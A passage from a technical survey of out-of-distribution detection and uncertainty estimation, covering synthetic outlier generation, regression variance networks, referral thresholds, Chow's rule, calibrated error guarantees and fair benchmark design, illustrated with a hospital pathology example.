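On CIFAR-100, BOOD lowered the average FPR95 from Dream-OOD's 40.3% to 10.7%, while accuracy fell from 78.9% to 78.0%. On textures, its FPR95 was 5.1% and its AUROC 98.7%. BOOD's AUROC was higher than DCM's on four of the five CIFAR-100 test collections, even though DCM was trained on samples from those collections. Synthetic outliers can therefore work better than real ones, at least when they come from a generator trained on billions of images.

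The gain was much smaller on the 100 ImageNet classes, where FPR95 fell from 38.8% to 35.4%. On SUN, one of the four test collections, FPR95 rose slightly, from 36.9% to 37.9%.

### Steering the image generator

In *GOOD*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that Dream-OOD gives little control over the images it generates. A small change to an embedding may leave the image looking familiar or turn it into something unrelated. Changing the embedding also mostly changes the image's content, while slides from a new hospital may differ only in appearance.

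GOOD steers an image generator as it removes noise. The generator starts with an ordinary prompt for a known class, so the image begins near the familiar data. At each step, GOOD estimates what the finished image will look like and uses an existing classifier to work out how to make it less familiar. One version raises the image's energy, and another increases the distance from its features to their $k$-th nearest neighbour in the training data. Neither version requires further training of the generator or the classifier.

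Small adjustments produce images that are almost familiar, and large ones produce obvious outliers. Gao and colleagues therefore use five values for each of two step sizes and train on images from all 25 combinations. They report that this detects unfamiliar inputs better than earlier synthesis methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

Some of this improvement may come from the suspicion score, which combines energy $\hat{E}$ with nearest-neighbour distance $D$:

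$$\text{score} = wD + (1-w)\hat{E}, \qquad w = 1 - e^{-a\,KL(q_{\text{test}}\,\|\,q_{\text{ID}})}$$

Here $q_{\text{test}}$ and $q_{\text{ID}}$ are the distributions of nearest-neighbour distances in the test set and in held-out familiar data, and $a$ is a positive constant. With $a = 1$, a divergence of 0.5 gives distance a weight of 0.39, and a divergence of 2 gives it 0.86. Because the weight depends on $q_{\text{test}}$, the system has to collect a batch of inputs before scoring any of them, and the score of one slide depends on which others are in the batch. Most competing methods score each image separately.

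*Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) adds a language model that can interpret images. This model supplies a text prompt for each familiar picture, and a diffusion model repeatedly edits the picture, using an energy score to guide the edits.

Other recent methods work only in feature space. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* generates outliers along the directions in which the features vary least. If the standard deviation is 3 in one direction and 0.5 in another, a point two units from the centre lies among the data in the first direction but four standard deviations out in the second. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) draws a sequence of outliers with long jumps between them, which makes them more varied. *VMF-GOS* (2026) is designed for datasets in which some classes have few examples,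 and samples virtual outliers from a ring of low likelihood instead of using an external image collection.

### Near-OOD tests and cost

It is unclear whether these gains hold on near-OOD inputs. The main comparisons of NPOS, Dream-OOD and BOOD use scenes, textures and other images unrelated to the training data, and Choi and colleagues' near-OOD tests include no method that synthesises outliers. VOS's object-detection test is somewhat closer, because the known and unknown objects both appear in everyday photographs. VOS outperformed the energy score in that test, but the detector still accepted nearly half of the unknown objects.

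Sampling features takes little time. On 100 ImageNet classes, training took 30.8 minutes with NPOS and 30.0 with VOS. Image generation takes much longer. If each image took two seconds on one processor, Dream-OOD's 100,000 images would take about 56 hours, and an engineer who changed the known classes would have to generate new images. GOOD avoids training a separate image network, but its guidance adds gradient calculations to every denoising step. None of these methods uses an image generator after training, so image generation does not slow down the deployed classifier.

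## Widening predicted error bars in regression

A regression network predicts a number, so it has no class probabilities to even out. It can also predict a variance, and a large variance indicates low confidence. Suppose a network estimates a tumour's diameter from a scan. A prediction of 12 mm with a variance of 1 means the true diameter should lie between about 10 and 14 mm in 95% of such cases. With a variance of 16, the range is about 4 to 20 mm. A hospital could refer every scan whose predicted variance exceeds a limit.

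### Mean-variance networks

A mean-variance network outputs a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$ for each input. It usually trains on the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which for one example is, apart from a constant,

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\log \sigma^2(x) + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{\sigma^2(x)}\right]$$

If the mean is off by 2, the loss is 2.0 with a variance of 1, 1.2 with a variance of 4 and 1.5 with a variance of 16. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error.

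Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019), in *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*, fitted such a network to a wavy curve with noise that grew from left to right. Within the range of the data, the predicted mean was almost perfect, but the predicted variance was much too small. Outside that range, the mean was wrong and the variance did not increase.

The predicted variance is too small because a large network can fit every training label exactly, including the noise. The squared error is then zero, and training can keep lowering the loss by shrinking the variance. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) found in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* that networks trained this way often predicted variances close to zero. The variances still tended to rank inputs correctly, and multiplying them all by a single number fitted on held-out data restored their scale.

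Outside the training data, the predicted variance is as arbitrary as a classifier's confidence. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes how a ReLU network extends the last linear piece or constant it reached at the edge of the data. Suppose two networks compute their variance as $\ln(1+e^t)$, which keeps it positive, and $t$ is 0.5 at the edge for both. They could fit the training data equally well even if, beyond the edge, $t$ rises by 0.1 per unit of distance in one and falls at the same rate in the other. Over the next 50 units, the variance would grow from 0.97 to 5.5 in the first network and shrink to 0.01 in the second.

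Classifiers have slightly more protection against overconfidence than regression networks. Jordahn and colleagues point out that a smooth two-class classifier has to be unsure near its decision boundary, because its output changes gradually there. A mean-variance network predicts the variance as a separate output, so a smooth mean doesn't constrain the variance.

Detlefsen and colleagues design the network's architecture so that error bars widen away from the training data. Their network blends its own variance with a preset one, and the preset variance gets more weight as the input moves away from a set of points that represent the training data. If the network's variance is 1 and the preset one is 9, an input that gives them equal weight gets a variance of 5. Segonne and colleagues object that such architectures are hard to tune, and they train on pseudo-inputs instead.

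### A distribution over precision

Their model assumes that the true value is normally distributed around $\mu(x)$ with an unknown precision $\tau$, which is 1 divided by the variance. Two further networks output the parameters $\alpha(x)$ and $\beta(x)$ of a Gamma distribution, which describes how plausible each precision is. The average precision is $\alpha/\beta$. Averaging the normal distribution over all precisions gives a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails. It has $2\alpha$ degrees of freedom, and for $\alpha > 1$ its variance is

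$$\frac{\beta}{\alpha-1} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha} \times \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}$$

Segonne and colleagues treat the first factor as aleatoric uncertainty and the second as epistemic. If $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 2$, the variance is 1, the product of an aleatoric factor of 0.67 and an epistemic factor of 1.5. If $\alpha = 30$ and $\beta = 20$, the aleatoric factor is the same, but the epistemic factor falls to 1.03 and the variance to 0.69.

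In ordinary statistics, the degrees of freedom grow with the number of observations, so the second factor can represent a lack of data. Here a network outputs $\alpha$, so $\alpha$ reflects the amount of data only if the network is trained to make it do so.

### The dissipative loss

The training objective, which Segonne and colleagues call the dissipative loss, pulls the Gamma distribution $q$ towards a fixed prior $p$:

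$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{train}}}\Big[-\mathbb{E}_{q(\tau|x)}\log p(y\mid x,\tau) + KL\big(q(\tau\mid x)\,\|\,p(\tau)\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}\in D_{\text{pseudo}}}\Big[KL\big(q(\tau\mid \hat{x})\,\|\,p(\tau)\big)\Big]$$

The bracketed term for training data is the negative of the ELBO, the variational objective from the earlier ablations. Pseudo-inputs have no labels, so only the pull towards the prior applies to them. The confidence loss treats outliers the same way, but with the uniform distribution in place of the prior.

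In the regression benchmarks, the prior was a Gamma distribution with parameters $a = 1.5$ and $b$, with $b$ chosen to make the prior's variance equal to the model's average squared error. If that average is 1, then $b = 0.5$. If the networks are flexible enough, the loss on familiar inputs is lowest when $\alpha = a + 1/2$ and $\beta = b + r/2$, where $r$ is the average squared error on that kind of input. On inputs that occur only as pseudo-inputs, the loss is lowest when $\alpha = a$ and $\beta = b$.

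| Input | Squared error $r$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Aleatoric factor | Epistemic factor | Predicted variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, little noise | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Familiar, noisy | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Pseudo-input | – | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 3 | 1.0 |

The variance on familiar inputs ends up halfway between the actual squared error and the prior's variance. The epistemic factor is 2 on every familiar input, so it separates familiar inputs from pseudo-inputs but doesn't measure how many similar examples the training data contain. The pseudo-input gets a smaller variance than the noisy familiar input. A hospital that refers scans above a fixed variance would therefore refer the familiar scan first.

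### Training the mean first

Segonne and colleagues train the mean until it is accurate, then freeze it and train $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In the Gaussian loss, the size of the gradient for the mean is the error divided by the variance. An error of 2 gives a gradient of 2 when the variance is 1, but only 0.125 when it is 16. If pseudo-inputs widened the variance too early, the network could stop correcting its mean. Detlefsen and colleagues give another reason to train the mean first, which is that a single observation provides no estimate of the variance around it unless the mean is already known.

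Recent results make joint training look less harmful. Jordahn and colleagues found that several jointly trained networks predicted the mean about as well as an ordinary network if training continued until the mean stopped improving. They suspect that researchers who reported otherwise had stopped training too early. Their own method still fits the variance after the mean, using held-out data and the frozen network's internal features. It matched or beat joint training on most tasks involving molecules, faces and tables of numbers, and for one molecular property, 200 held-out examples were enough for it to beat joint training. But on out-of-distribution molecules, it did only about as well as the other methods.

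Training still requires unfamiliar examples when the mean prediction is frozen. *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks* (2025) adds a variance network to a frozen regression model. It argues that the variance will rise on unfamiliar inputs, assuming the training data is sufficiently diverse and comes from both inside and outside the familiar distribution.

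### Noise contrastive priors

Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, train the mean and its uncertainty together. They pull the prediction at noisy copies of the training inputs towards a wide normal distribution, usually centred on the original label. In their main version, the last layer's weights for the mean are random variables, so different draws give different means, and the variance of those means is the epistemic uncertainty. A separate output predicts the noise in the data.

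This ties the uncertainty to the mean. Suppose the last layer multiplies one feature by a random weight, and the feature is 1.0 for a clean input and 1.1 for its noisy copy. Raising the variance to 1.21 at the noisy copy also raises it to 1 at the clean input, unless training moves the two feature values apart. Segonne and colleagues argue that this trade-off damages the mean prediction.

Hafner and colleagues saw little such damage when they predicted flight delays. With all 700,000 training flights, the typical error was 24.71 minutes with the noise prior and 24.59 without, and the likelihood was the same. When the network instead started with ten labelled flights and repeatedly chose ten more to learn from, the noise prior lowered the error on later flights and gave much better likelihoods, while the networks without it overfitted. The prior helped at every noise level they tried.

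They also tested a simpler model with a second output for the probability that an input is unfamiliar. The model mixes its prediction with a fixed wide distribution according to that probability, much like a reject class adapted to regression.

### Results on 24 regression tasks

The 24 tasks are the 12 datasets from the earlier ablations plus a version of each with a gap in its training data. To make the gap, Segonne and colleagues sorted the examples by one feature and moved the middle third to the test set, repeating this for each feature. The table shows the number of tasks on which each method had the best average. It omits three methods, so the columns do not all add up to 24.

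| Method | Variational objective | Log-likelihood | Error of the mean | Error of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissipative loss | 21 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Same model, no pseudo-inputs | 3 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Deep ensemble | not scored | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | not scored | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Noise contrastive prior | not scored | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bayes by Backprop | not scored | 11 | 8 | 8 |

The variational objective strongly favours the dissipative loss. Only three methods have a score on it, and the other two are variants of the same model. The objective also subtracts the distance to the prior, which training on pseudo-inputs reduces. On the power plant data, for example, pseudo-inputs made the predictions worse, lowering the log-likelihood from −0.03 to −0.07, but raised the variational objective from −0.16 to −0.14 because the Gamma distributions were closer to the prior.

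Log-likelihood is a fairer comparison because it depends only on how much probability a model gives to the true values. Some results for Bayes by Backprop, which learns a distribution over every weight and appears to win easily, are hard to believe. Its typical error on red wine quality, a score given by human tasters, was 0.01 standard deviations, while most other methods had errors between 0.76 and 1.13. Eight of its 11 log-likelihood wins are on tasks where its error was 0.01 or less, and it has no results on six of the 24 tasks. The noise contrastive prior also has suspiciously small errors on those eight tasks. Even without these two methods, the dissipative loss would not have won any of the eight.

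The evidence for pseudo-inputs is somewhat better on the gap tasks. Pseudo-inputs raised the log-likelihood on seven of the 12 tasks with a gap, compared with three of the 12 without one. Most of these differences were smaller than the variation between runs. The gaps also lie between training examples, so these tasks provide little evidence about inputs beyond the edge of the data.

### Image models

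Segonne and colleagues also applied the loss to variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short code and then reconstruct it as a mean and a variance for every pixel. Again they trained the means first, then trained the variances using pseudo-inputs among the codes.

| Images | Log-likelihood, ordinary | Log-likelihood, dissipative | Sample error, ordinary | Sample error, dissipative |
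|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 2,216 | 2,350 | 0.171 | 0.158 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 4,305 | 4,133 | 0.097 | 0.087 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,931 | 2,669 | 0.154 | 0.129 |

Sample error measures the difference between an original image and a random draw from the model's predicted distribution. It fell on all three datasets, and the samples looked more realistic. But the average squared difference is the squared error of the mean plus the predicted variance, so a model can reduce sample error just by predicting smaller variances. Likelihoods got worse on house numbers and CIFAR-10. Segonne and colleagues suggest that a single prior for every pixel and colour channel did not suit colour images.

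The clothing model also separated clothing from handwritten digits and letters very well. This test replaced the constant prior with one whose variance grew with distance from the familiar codes. The part of the model that produces the codes was also refitted, using the unfamiliar images, so the result depends on more than the dissipative loss.

### Ensembles trained to disagree

An ensemble's total variance is the average noise variance its networks predict plus the variance of their means. If four networks estimate a diameter as 10, 11, 13 and 14 mm and predict an average noise variance of 1, the total is 1 + 2.5 = 3.5. But the networks can agree by chance on an unfamiliar input. *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives an artificial example in which even 120 networks agreed far too closely in a region without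 data.

MOD rewards the networks for disagreeing on pseudo-inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space. The MOD paper proves that the uniform distribution has the smallest worst-case KL divergence from whatever distribution the unfamiliar inputs follow. That worst case is still large, at $\ln N$ for an input space with $N$ possible values. When inputs have many features, almost all the draws will also be unlike anything the system encounters.

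MOD had a better likelihood than an ordinary ensemble on unfamiliar examples in six of nine datasets. The unfamiliar examples were those with the highest 5% of target values, so the test checked whether the model's predictions allowed for unusually large values. On another 38 datasets, about proteins that bind to DNA, the result depended on which sequences were treated as unfamiliar. MOD beat the ordinary ensemble on 26 when they were the sequences with the strongest binding, but on only 20 when they were sequences with an unusual chemical composition. The second test is closer to the hospital's problem because the shift is in the inputs.

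MOD also improved likelihoods when the networks estimated people's ages from photographs and the test set contained the oldest 10%. Its results on familiar photographs improved slightly too, so training the means to disagree elsewhere need not harm predictions on familiar inputs. The weight of the reward has to be chosen carefully, because a large weight made the ensemble unsure everywhere in the artificial example.

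### Density uncertainty layers

Park and Blei (2024), in *Density Uncertainty Layers for Reliable Uncertainty Estimation*, avoid pseudo-inputs by making each layer's variance depend on how unusual its input is:

$$\text{variance} = g\,E(h) + c, \qquad E(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,h^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h$$

Here $h$ is the layer's input, $\Sigma$ describes how those inputs vary in the training data, and $g$ and $c$ are learned. With one feature, $\Sigma = 1$, $g = 0.2$ and $c = 1$, the variance is 1.1 at $h = 1$ and 3.5 at $h = 5$. Bayesian linear regression automatically gives a variance of this form.

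The test used a curve with training inputs between −4 and −2 and between 2 and 4. The density layers gave wider error bars in the gap, while the other methods gave flat or very narrow ones. The increase must come from the later layer, which works on the network's features, because the first layer's $E$ is zero at the centre of the gap. This suggests that the method depends on those features distinguishing inputs in the gap from the training data.

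The layers also work in classifiers. On CIFAR-100, a small network had a calibration error of 1.1% with them, compared with 4.1% for the best alternative. The gap was smaller on a larger network, where the errors were 2.9% with the layers and 3.2% with the best alternative.

### Priors over functions

Bayesian neural networks usually have a prior over their weights, which gives little indication of how the network will behave on unfamiliar inputs. A function-space prior applies to the network's predictions instead. Engineers can't check every possible input, so they apply the prior at a limited set, often called context points. Hafner and colleagues interpret their noise contrastive prior this way, with the noisy inputs as the context points. Their derivation is approximate because it assumes that each function comes from only one set of weights, when many sets can produce the same function.

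Context points can also come from unlabelled data. In *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (2025), a single network estimates the variance that an ensemble would have. The estimate starts from a prior uncertainty and subtracts a term for how much the training data reveal about the input. Adding unlabelled data from the region of interest improves the estimate, so the new hospital's scans could serve as context points even without measured diameters.

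### How wide the error bars need to be

Segonne and colleagues show that the variance usually moves close to a chosen prior away from the data, and they call the resulting estimates robust. This makes the variance predictable, but the prior may still be too narrow. In their benchmarks, the prior reflects the average error across the whole dataset, while errors on unfamiliar inputs can be far larger. On their naval propulsion data, the typical error of the predicted mean was 0.09 standard deviations in the ordinary version and 1.37 in the version with a gap. Error bars based on the first figure would be about 15 times too narrow for the second.

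*Beyond Constant Error* (2026) combines several physical models to predict the properties of unmeasured atomic nuclei, and compares constant error bars with ones that widen steadily with distance from the known nuclei. In tests on synthetic data, the constant error bars were overconfident far from the known nuclei. The widening ones were better in almost all the cases where the constant ones did badly.

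Error bars can still widen too slowly. *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) makes a network's weights depend on the input, so that its uncertainty can vary with the input too. On simple curves, the predicted variance grew closely in line with the error outside the training range. On harder, oscillating curves, the variance rose too little, but it was still useful for ranking predictions by likely error.

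Distance from the training data is also an imperfect guide to error. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, give an example with one feature and two classes. A model trained on data near the boundary between the classes can do well on distant inputs because it has learned where the boundary is, while a model trained only on data at the two extremes may do badly in the middle. Their method draws small samples from the training data to simulate shifts and learns which shifts make predictions worse. They report better uncertainty estimates than earlier methods on real and synthetic data.

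In a stricter sense of "robust", 90% error bars would contain the true value 90% of the time, even after the inputs change. None of the six measures in Segonne and colleagues' benchmark tests this. Conformal prediction uses labelled calibration data to set the width of the error bars to aim for 90% coverage, but its standard guarantee assumes that new inputs resemble the calibration data. *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to shifted inputs, using a simplified estimate of how their distribution differs from the calibration data's.

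## Setting the threshold and measuring the result

Every method so far produces a score, such as confidence, energy or a predicted variance. To use this score, a hospital has to choose the threshold at which the system refers a slide to a pathologist. It can start from a limit stated in advance.

| Limit | Threshold on the suspicion score | Held-out data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Refer at most 10% of slides | The score that 10% of slides exceed | Unlabelled slides from deployment |
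| Flag at most 5% of known slides | The score that 5% of known slides exceed | Known slides |
| Catch at least 95% of unknown slides | The score that 95% of unknown slides exceed | Unknown slides |
| At most 5% of accepted answers wrong | The most lenient one that meets the limit | Labelled slides |

A limit on missed unknown slides is the hardest to apply, because unknown slides are rare. If they make up 2% of the total, the hospital has to examine about 5,000 slides to find 100 of them. If the detector catches 95 of those 100, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate runs from 89% to 98%. To apply a limit on false alarms, the hospital needs only known slides, which are plentiful.

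The engineer then keeps the threshold fixed and checks it on data from a later month or another site. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) follows a similar procedure for detectors of malicious instructions in text sent to a language model. It sets each threshold on validation data alone and uses it unchanged on every shifted test set.

AUROC cannot replace this check. Suppose the scores of known slides follow a normal distribution and the threshold flags 5% of them. At another hospital, a different stain raises the score of every slide, known or unknown, by one standard deviation. The AUROC stays the same, but the old threshold now flags 26% of known slides.

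### Rare unknowns and false alarms

Suppose 200 of 10,000 inputs (2%) are unknown. Two detectors have their thresholds set to catch 95% of the unknown inputs, but they differ in FPR95, the share of the 9,800 known inputs they flag at those thresholds.

| FPR95 | Unknown inputs flagged | Known inputs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 190 | 2,940 | 6% |
| 1% | 190 | 98 | 66% |

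If both groups' scores follow normal distributions of equal width, the AUROCs are about 94% and 99.8%. Both are high, but a pathologist using the first detector would still look at about 16 flagged slides for each unknown one.

Unlike AUROC, the share of correct flags depends on how common unknown inputs are. Many test sets contain a much higher share of unknown inputs than a hospital would see. If half the inputs were unknown, 76% of the first detector's flags would be correct. A common setting accepts 95% of known inputs, so it wrongly flags 490 of the 9,800. Even a detector that ranked every input perfectly would flag those 490 along with all 200 unknown inputs, so only 29% of its 690 flags would be correct.

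Catching 95% is also an arbitrary target. Suppose missing an unknown input is as harmful as 50 false alarms. At the 95% threshold, the weaker detector's 2,940 false alarms and 10 misses are together as harmful as 3,440 false alarms. With the same normal distributions, the least harmful threshold catches only 86% of unknown inputs but cuts false alarms to about 1,380, which reduces the total harm to the equivalent of about 2,750 false alarms.

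AUROC is still useful for shortlisting detectors. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors for agents trained by trial and error, found that the same detector did best on both AUROC and FPR95 for eight of nine kinds of anomaly. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) found that in 83% of 48 comparisons, the winner under an area measure similar to AURC was also in the top group under FPR95. But *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* found that the best detectors by ranking were not always the best when few false alarms were allowed.

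### Chow's rule

The earlier rule for guarding against ordinary mistakes also follows from costs, with 1 for a wrong answer and $c$ for a referral. If the likeliest class has a true probability of $p_{\max}$, answering costs $1 - p_{\max}$ on average, so the system should refer the input when

$$1 - p_{\max} > c, \qquad \text{that is, when } p_{\max} < 1 - c$$

This is Chow's rule, which *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) traces to work by Chow in 1957 and 1970. If a referral is a fifth as bad as a mistake, the threshold is 0.8. With $C$ classes, $p_{\max}$ is never below $1/C$, so a referral is never worthwhile if it is more than $1 - 1/C$ times as bad as a mistake.

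The same reasoning works when some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose the penalty is 100 for a missed tumour, 5 for a false tumour diagnosis and 1 for a referral. For a slide with tumour probability $t$, the expected penalty is $100t$ for answering "normal" and $5(1-t)$ for answering "tumour". To minimise this penalty, the system should answer "normal" when $t$ is below 0.01, "tumour" when it is above 0.8, and refer everything in between.

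Chow's rule assumes that the true probabilities are known, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. DCM's probabilities are deliberately too low. With ten classes, $\lambda = 0.5$ and known inputs equally common in both datasets, the optimum derived earlier turns a true probability of 0.8 into a confidence of 0.57. However, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system only has to determine which side of the threshold the true probability is on.

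An engineer can therefore try several thresholds on labelled held-out data and keep the one with the lowest loss, counting each error as 1 and each referral as $c$. Suppose $c = 0.2$ and there are 1,000 slides. If referring 100 of them leaves 60 errors, the loss is $0.2 \times 100 + 60 = 80$. If referring 200 leaves 30 errors, the loss is 70, and if referring 400 leaves 10, it is 90. Of the three, the engineer would keep the threshold that refers 200 slides.

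Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, extend Chow's rule to unknown inputs. Let $r(x)$ be the number of unknown inputs like $x$ for each known one, and let accepting an unknown input cost $m$. If only referrals of known inputs cost anything, the best rule is to refer when

$$(1 - p_{\max}) + m\,r(x) > c$$

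With $c = 0.2$ and $m = 2$, a slide with a 95% probability of tumour should go to a pathologist if $r$ is above 0.075, and a slide with a 75% probability should go whatever the value of $r$. The right confidence threshold therefore varies from slide to slide, and a single fixed threshold can fail badly. In an example from Narasimhan and colleagues, the known classes are always equally likely, so confidence is the same for every input. A fixed threshold then accepts all inputs or none, however likely an unknown class is.

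### Guarantees on accepted answers

A threshold that gave 4% errors on held-out slides may give more on new ones by chance alone. *COIN*, a method that Wang, Duan and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, allows for this. They designed it for language models that answer questions, but the calculation applies to any classifier with a suspicion score. The user chooses an error limit $\alpha$ and an acceptable probability $\delta$ that the guarantee fails. COIN then works in three steps:

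1. For each candidate threshold, it counts the accepted answers in the calibration data and how many of them are wrong.
2. It calculates an upper bound on the true error rate, using a standard formula called the Clopper–Pearson interval. The bound is the highest error rate at which so few mistakes would still occur with probability $\delta$.
3. It picks the most lenient threshold for which this bound, and the bound at every stricter threshold, is at most $\alpha$.

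The table shows an example with $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both at 5%.

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| Medium | 400 | 10 | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| Lenient | 600 | 24 | 4.0% | 5.6% |

COIN would choose the medium threshold, although the lenient one also had an observed error rate below 5%. COIN can try many thresholds without a further correction because it requires the bound to hold at every stricter threshold. It could only end up with an error rate above the limit by passing the first threshold at which the true rate exceeds 5%, and the bound fails there with probability at most 5%.

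Taken literally, the third step can never succeed, because the strictest thresholds accept too few answers. Even with no mistakes, the bound needs 59 accepted answers to fall below 5% and 299 to fall below 1%. The engineer therefore has to fix in advance a starting threshold that accepts enough answers.

COIN can also use Hoeffding's inequality, which is faster to calculate but gives a looser bound. In the example, its bounds would be between 8% and 10%, so none of the thresholds would qualify.

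In tests on multiple-choice questions with one 14-billion-parameter model, COIN kept 85% of the correct answers at an error limit of 15%. That was 36 percentage points more than an earlier method with a similar guarantee. When only a tenth of the data was available for calibration, the average error rate was 13.1%, still below the limit. The looser bound sometimes appeared to keep more correct answers than the tighter one, which should be impossible at the same limit. This is probably because any trial whose test error exceeded the limit was scored as keeping no correct answers.

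The guarantee assumes that calibration and deployment data are independent draws from the same distribution. Slides from a new hospital break this assumption, and calibrating on more slides from the old hospitals does not help. If the accepted cases at the new hospital differ from the old ones by a total variation distance of 0.1, a 5% limit could become a 15% error rate. The new hospital would have to label some of its own slides and recalibrate on them. These slides must be separate from the misclassified examples used to train DCM, because the network has already been trained to give those low confidence. The limit also applies only to the average error rate, so the rate for a rare tumour type could be far higher.

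*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) notes that little theory exists about abstention under distribution shift. It applies Chow's costs directly to the shifted data, without limiting how many familiar inputs the system rejects.

### Rules for a fair test

A test is too easy if the training outliers come from the same source as the test outliers. Narasimhan and colleagues compared methods by average loss over all referral rates, with CIFAR-100 as the known data. Their estimator trained on outliers was the best method on five of seven test collections when its training outliers came from the same collection. When they came from elsewhere, it was best in only three of ten tests, and versions that used no outliers were best in the rest. Yet outliers made up 90% of the unlabelled training data in those ten tests, compared with 10% in the other seven.

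In a smaller example, Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as a reject class. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did poorly at rejecting hamsters and mice.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark meant to prevent such leakage. In the benchmark's first version, some classes appeared among both the training and the test outliers. For its CIFAR tests, the new version takes the 800 ImageNet classes that are not in TinyImageNet and removes 203 related to CIFAR classes. The remaining 597 form the training outliers, TIN-597. The training and test outliers no longer share classes, but some still share a source, because TinyImageNet, one of the test collections, also comes from ImageNet.

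Researchers should not tune a method on the test outliers either. Lee and colleagues tuned their GAN this way, whereas OpenOOD reserves other outlier classes for tuning. OpenOOD also reports near-OOD and far-OOD results separately, and excludes resized versions of LSUN and TinyImageNet because their visible processing artefacts make them too easy to detect.

Every detection result should be reported with the classifier's accuracy on known inputs. UDG, a method that clusters mixed unlabelled images, raised the near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 88.0% to 89.9% but lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 92.4%. Measuring the variation in results also requires several training runs. With CIFAR-100, Outlier Exposure had an AUROC on far-OOD images 3.7 points higher than an ordinary network's, but its AUROC had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs.

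### Outlier training at small and large scale

OpenOOD's results for Outlier Exposure are averages over three runs. The table gives AUROC, and the baseline is plain confidence from an ordinary network. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and its training outliers come from the other 800 classes.

| Training data | OOD images | Ordinary network | Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 88.0% | 94.8% |
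| CIFAR-10 | far | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 80.3% | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 77.8% | 81.4% |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 83.3% | 84.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 90.1% | 89.0% |

Accuracy fell by only about half a point. But the gains are large only on the small CIFAR images, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the large gain on near-OOD images with CIFAR-100 to the similarity between TIN-597 and TinyImageNet. With ImageNet-200, a method that only prunes an ordinary network's internal features reached 93.9% on far-OOD images. Zhang and colleagues did not test outlier training on all 1,000 ImageNet classes because they could not easily find training images that did not overlap with the test outliers.

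Synthetic outliers also did not consistently improve near-OOD detection in the benchmark. VOS scored within 0.2 points of the energy score from an ordinary network on all three datasets. NPOS beat plain confidence by 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 but was 1.9 points worse on CIFAR-100 and 3.9 points worse on ImageNet-200. Its strength on ImageNet-200 was limited to far-OOD images, where it reached 94.5%.

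Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, found a sharper contrast between small and large scale, averaging over five runs. On CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure raised the average AUROC over six collections from 93.4% to 98.6%. They then trained larger networks on ImageNet and on detailed categories of birds, cars and aircraft, and tested them on held-out classes. An ordinary network averaged 84.1%. Outlier Exposure lowered this to 81.0% with photographs of places as the outliers and to 74.2% with YFCC15M, a collection of web photographs. (These averages come from the eight individual results. The printed averages for Outlier Exposure, 80.8% and 71.1%, do not match them.)

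They attribute the difference to how similarly the network responded to the training outliers and the test outliers. The responses were much alike in the small tests but less so at large scale, where the authors found it hard to collect outliers that covered the range of possible changes. Training on the place photographs did slightly improve detection of new ImageNet classes.

Most of these tests measure only whether a detector can recognise new classes. Zhang and colleagues also added corrupted, restyled and newly collected ImageNet photographs, whose labels were still valid, to the known images. With plain confidence as the detection score, near-OOD AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. A similar detector at the new hospital might flag ordinary tissue only because of its stain.

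### A strict split for time series

*Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni, 2026) separates training and test outliers more strictly. Its benchmark uses 158 datasets of measurements over time, such as heart recordings and movement data. Each dataset serves in turn as the known data. Other datasets of the same signal type count as near-OOD, and the rest count as far-OOD. A network tested on near-OOD data may train only on far-OOD outliers, and vice versa.

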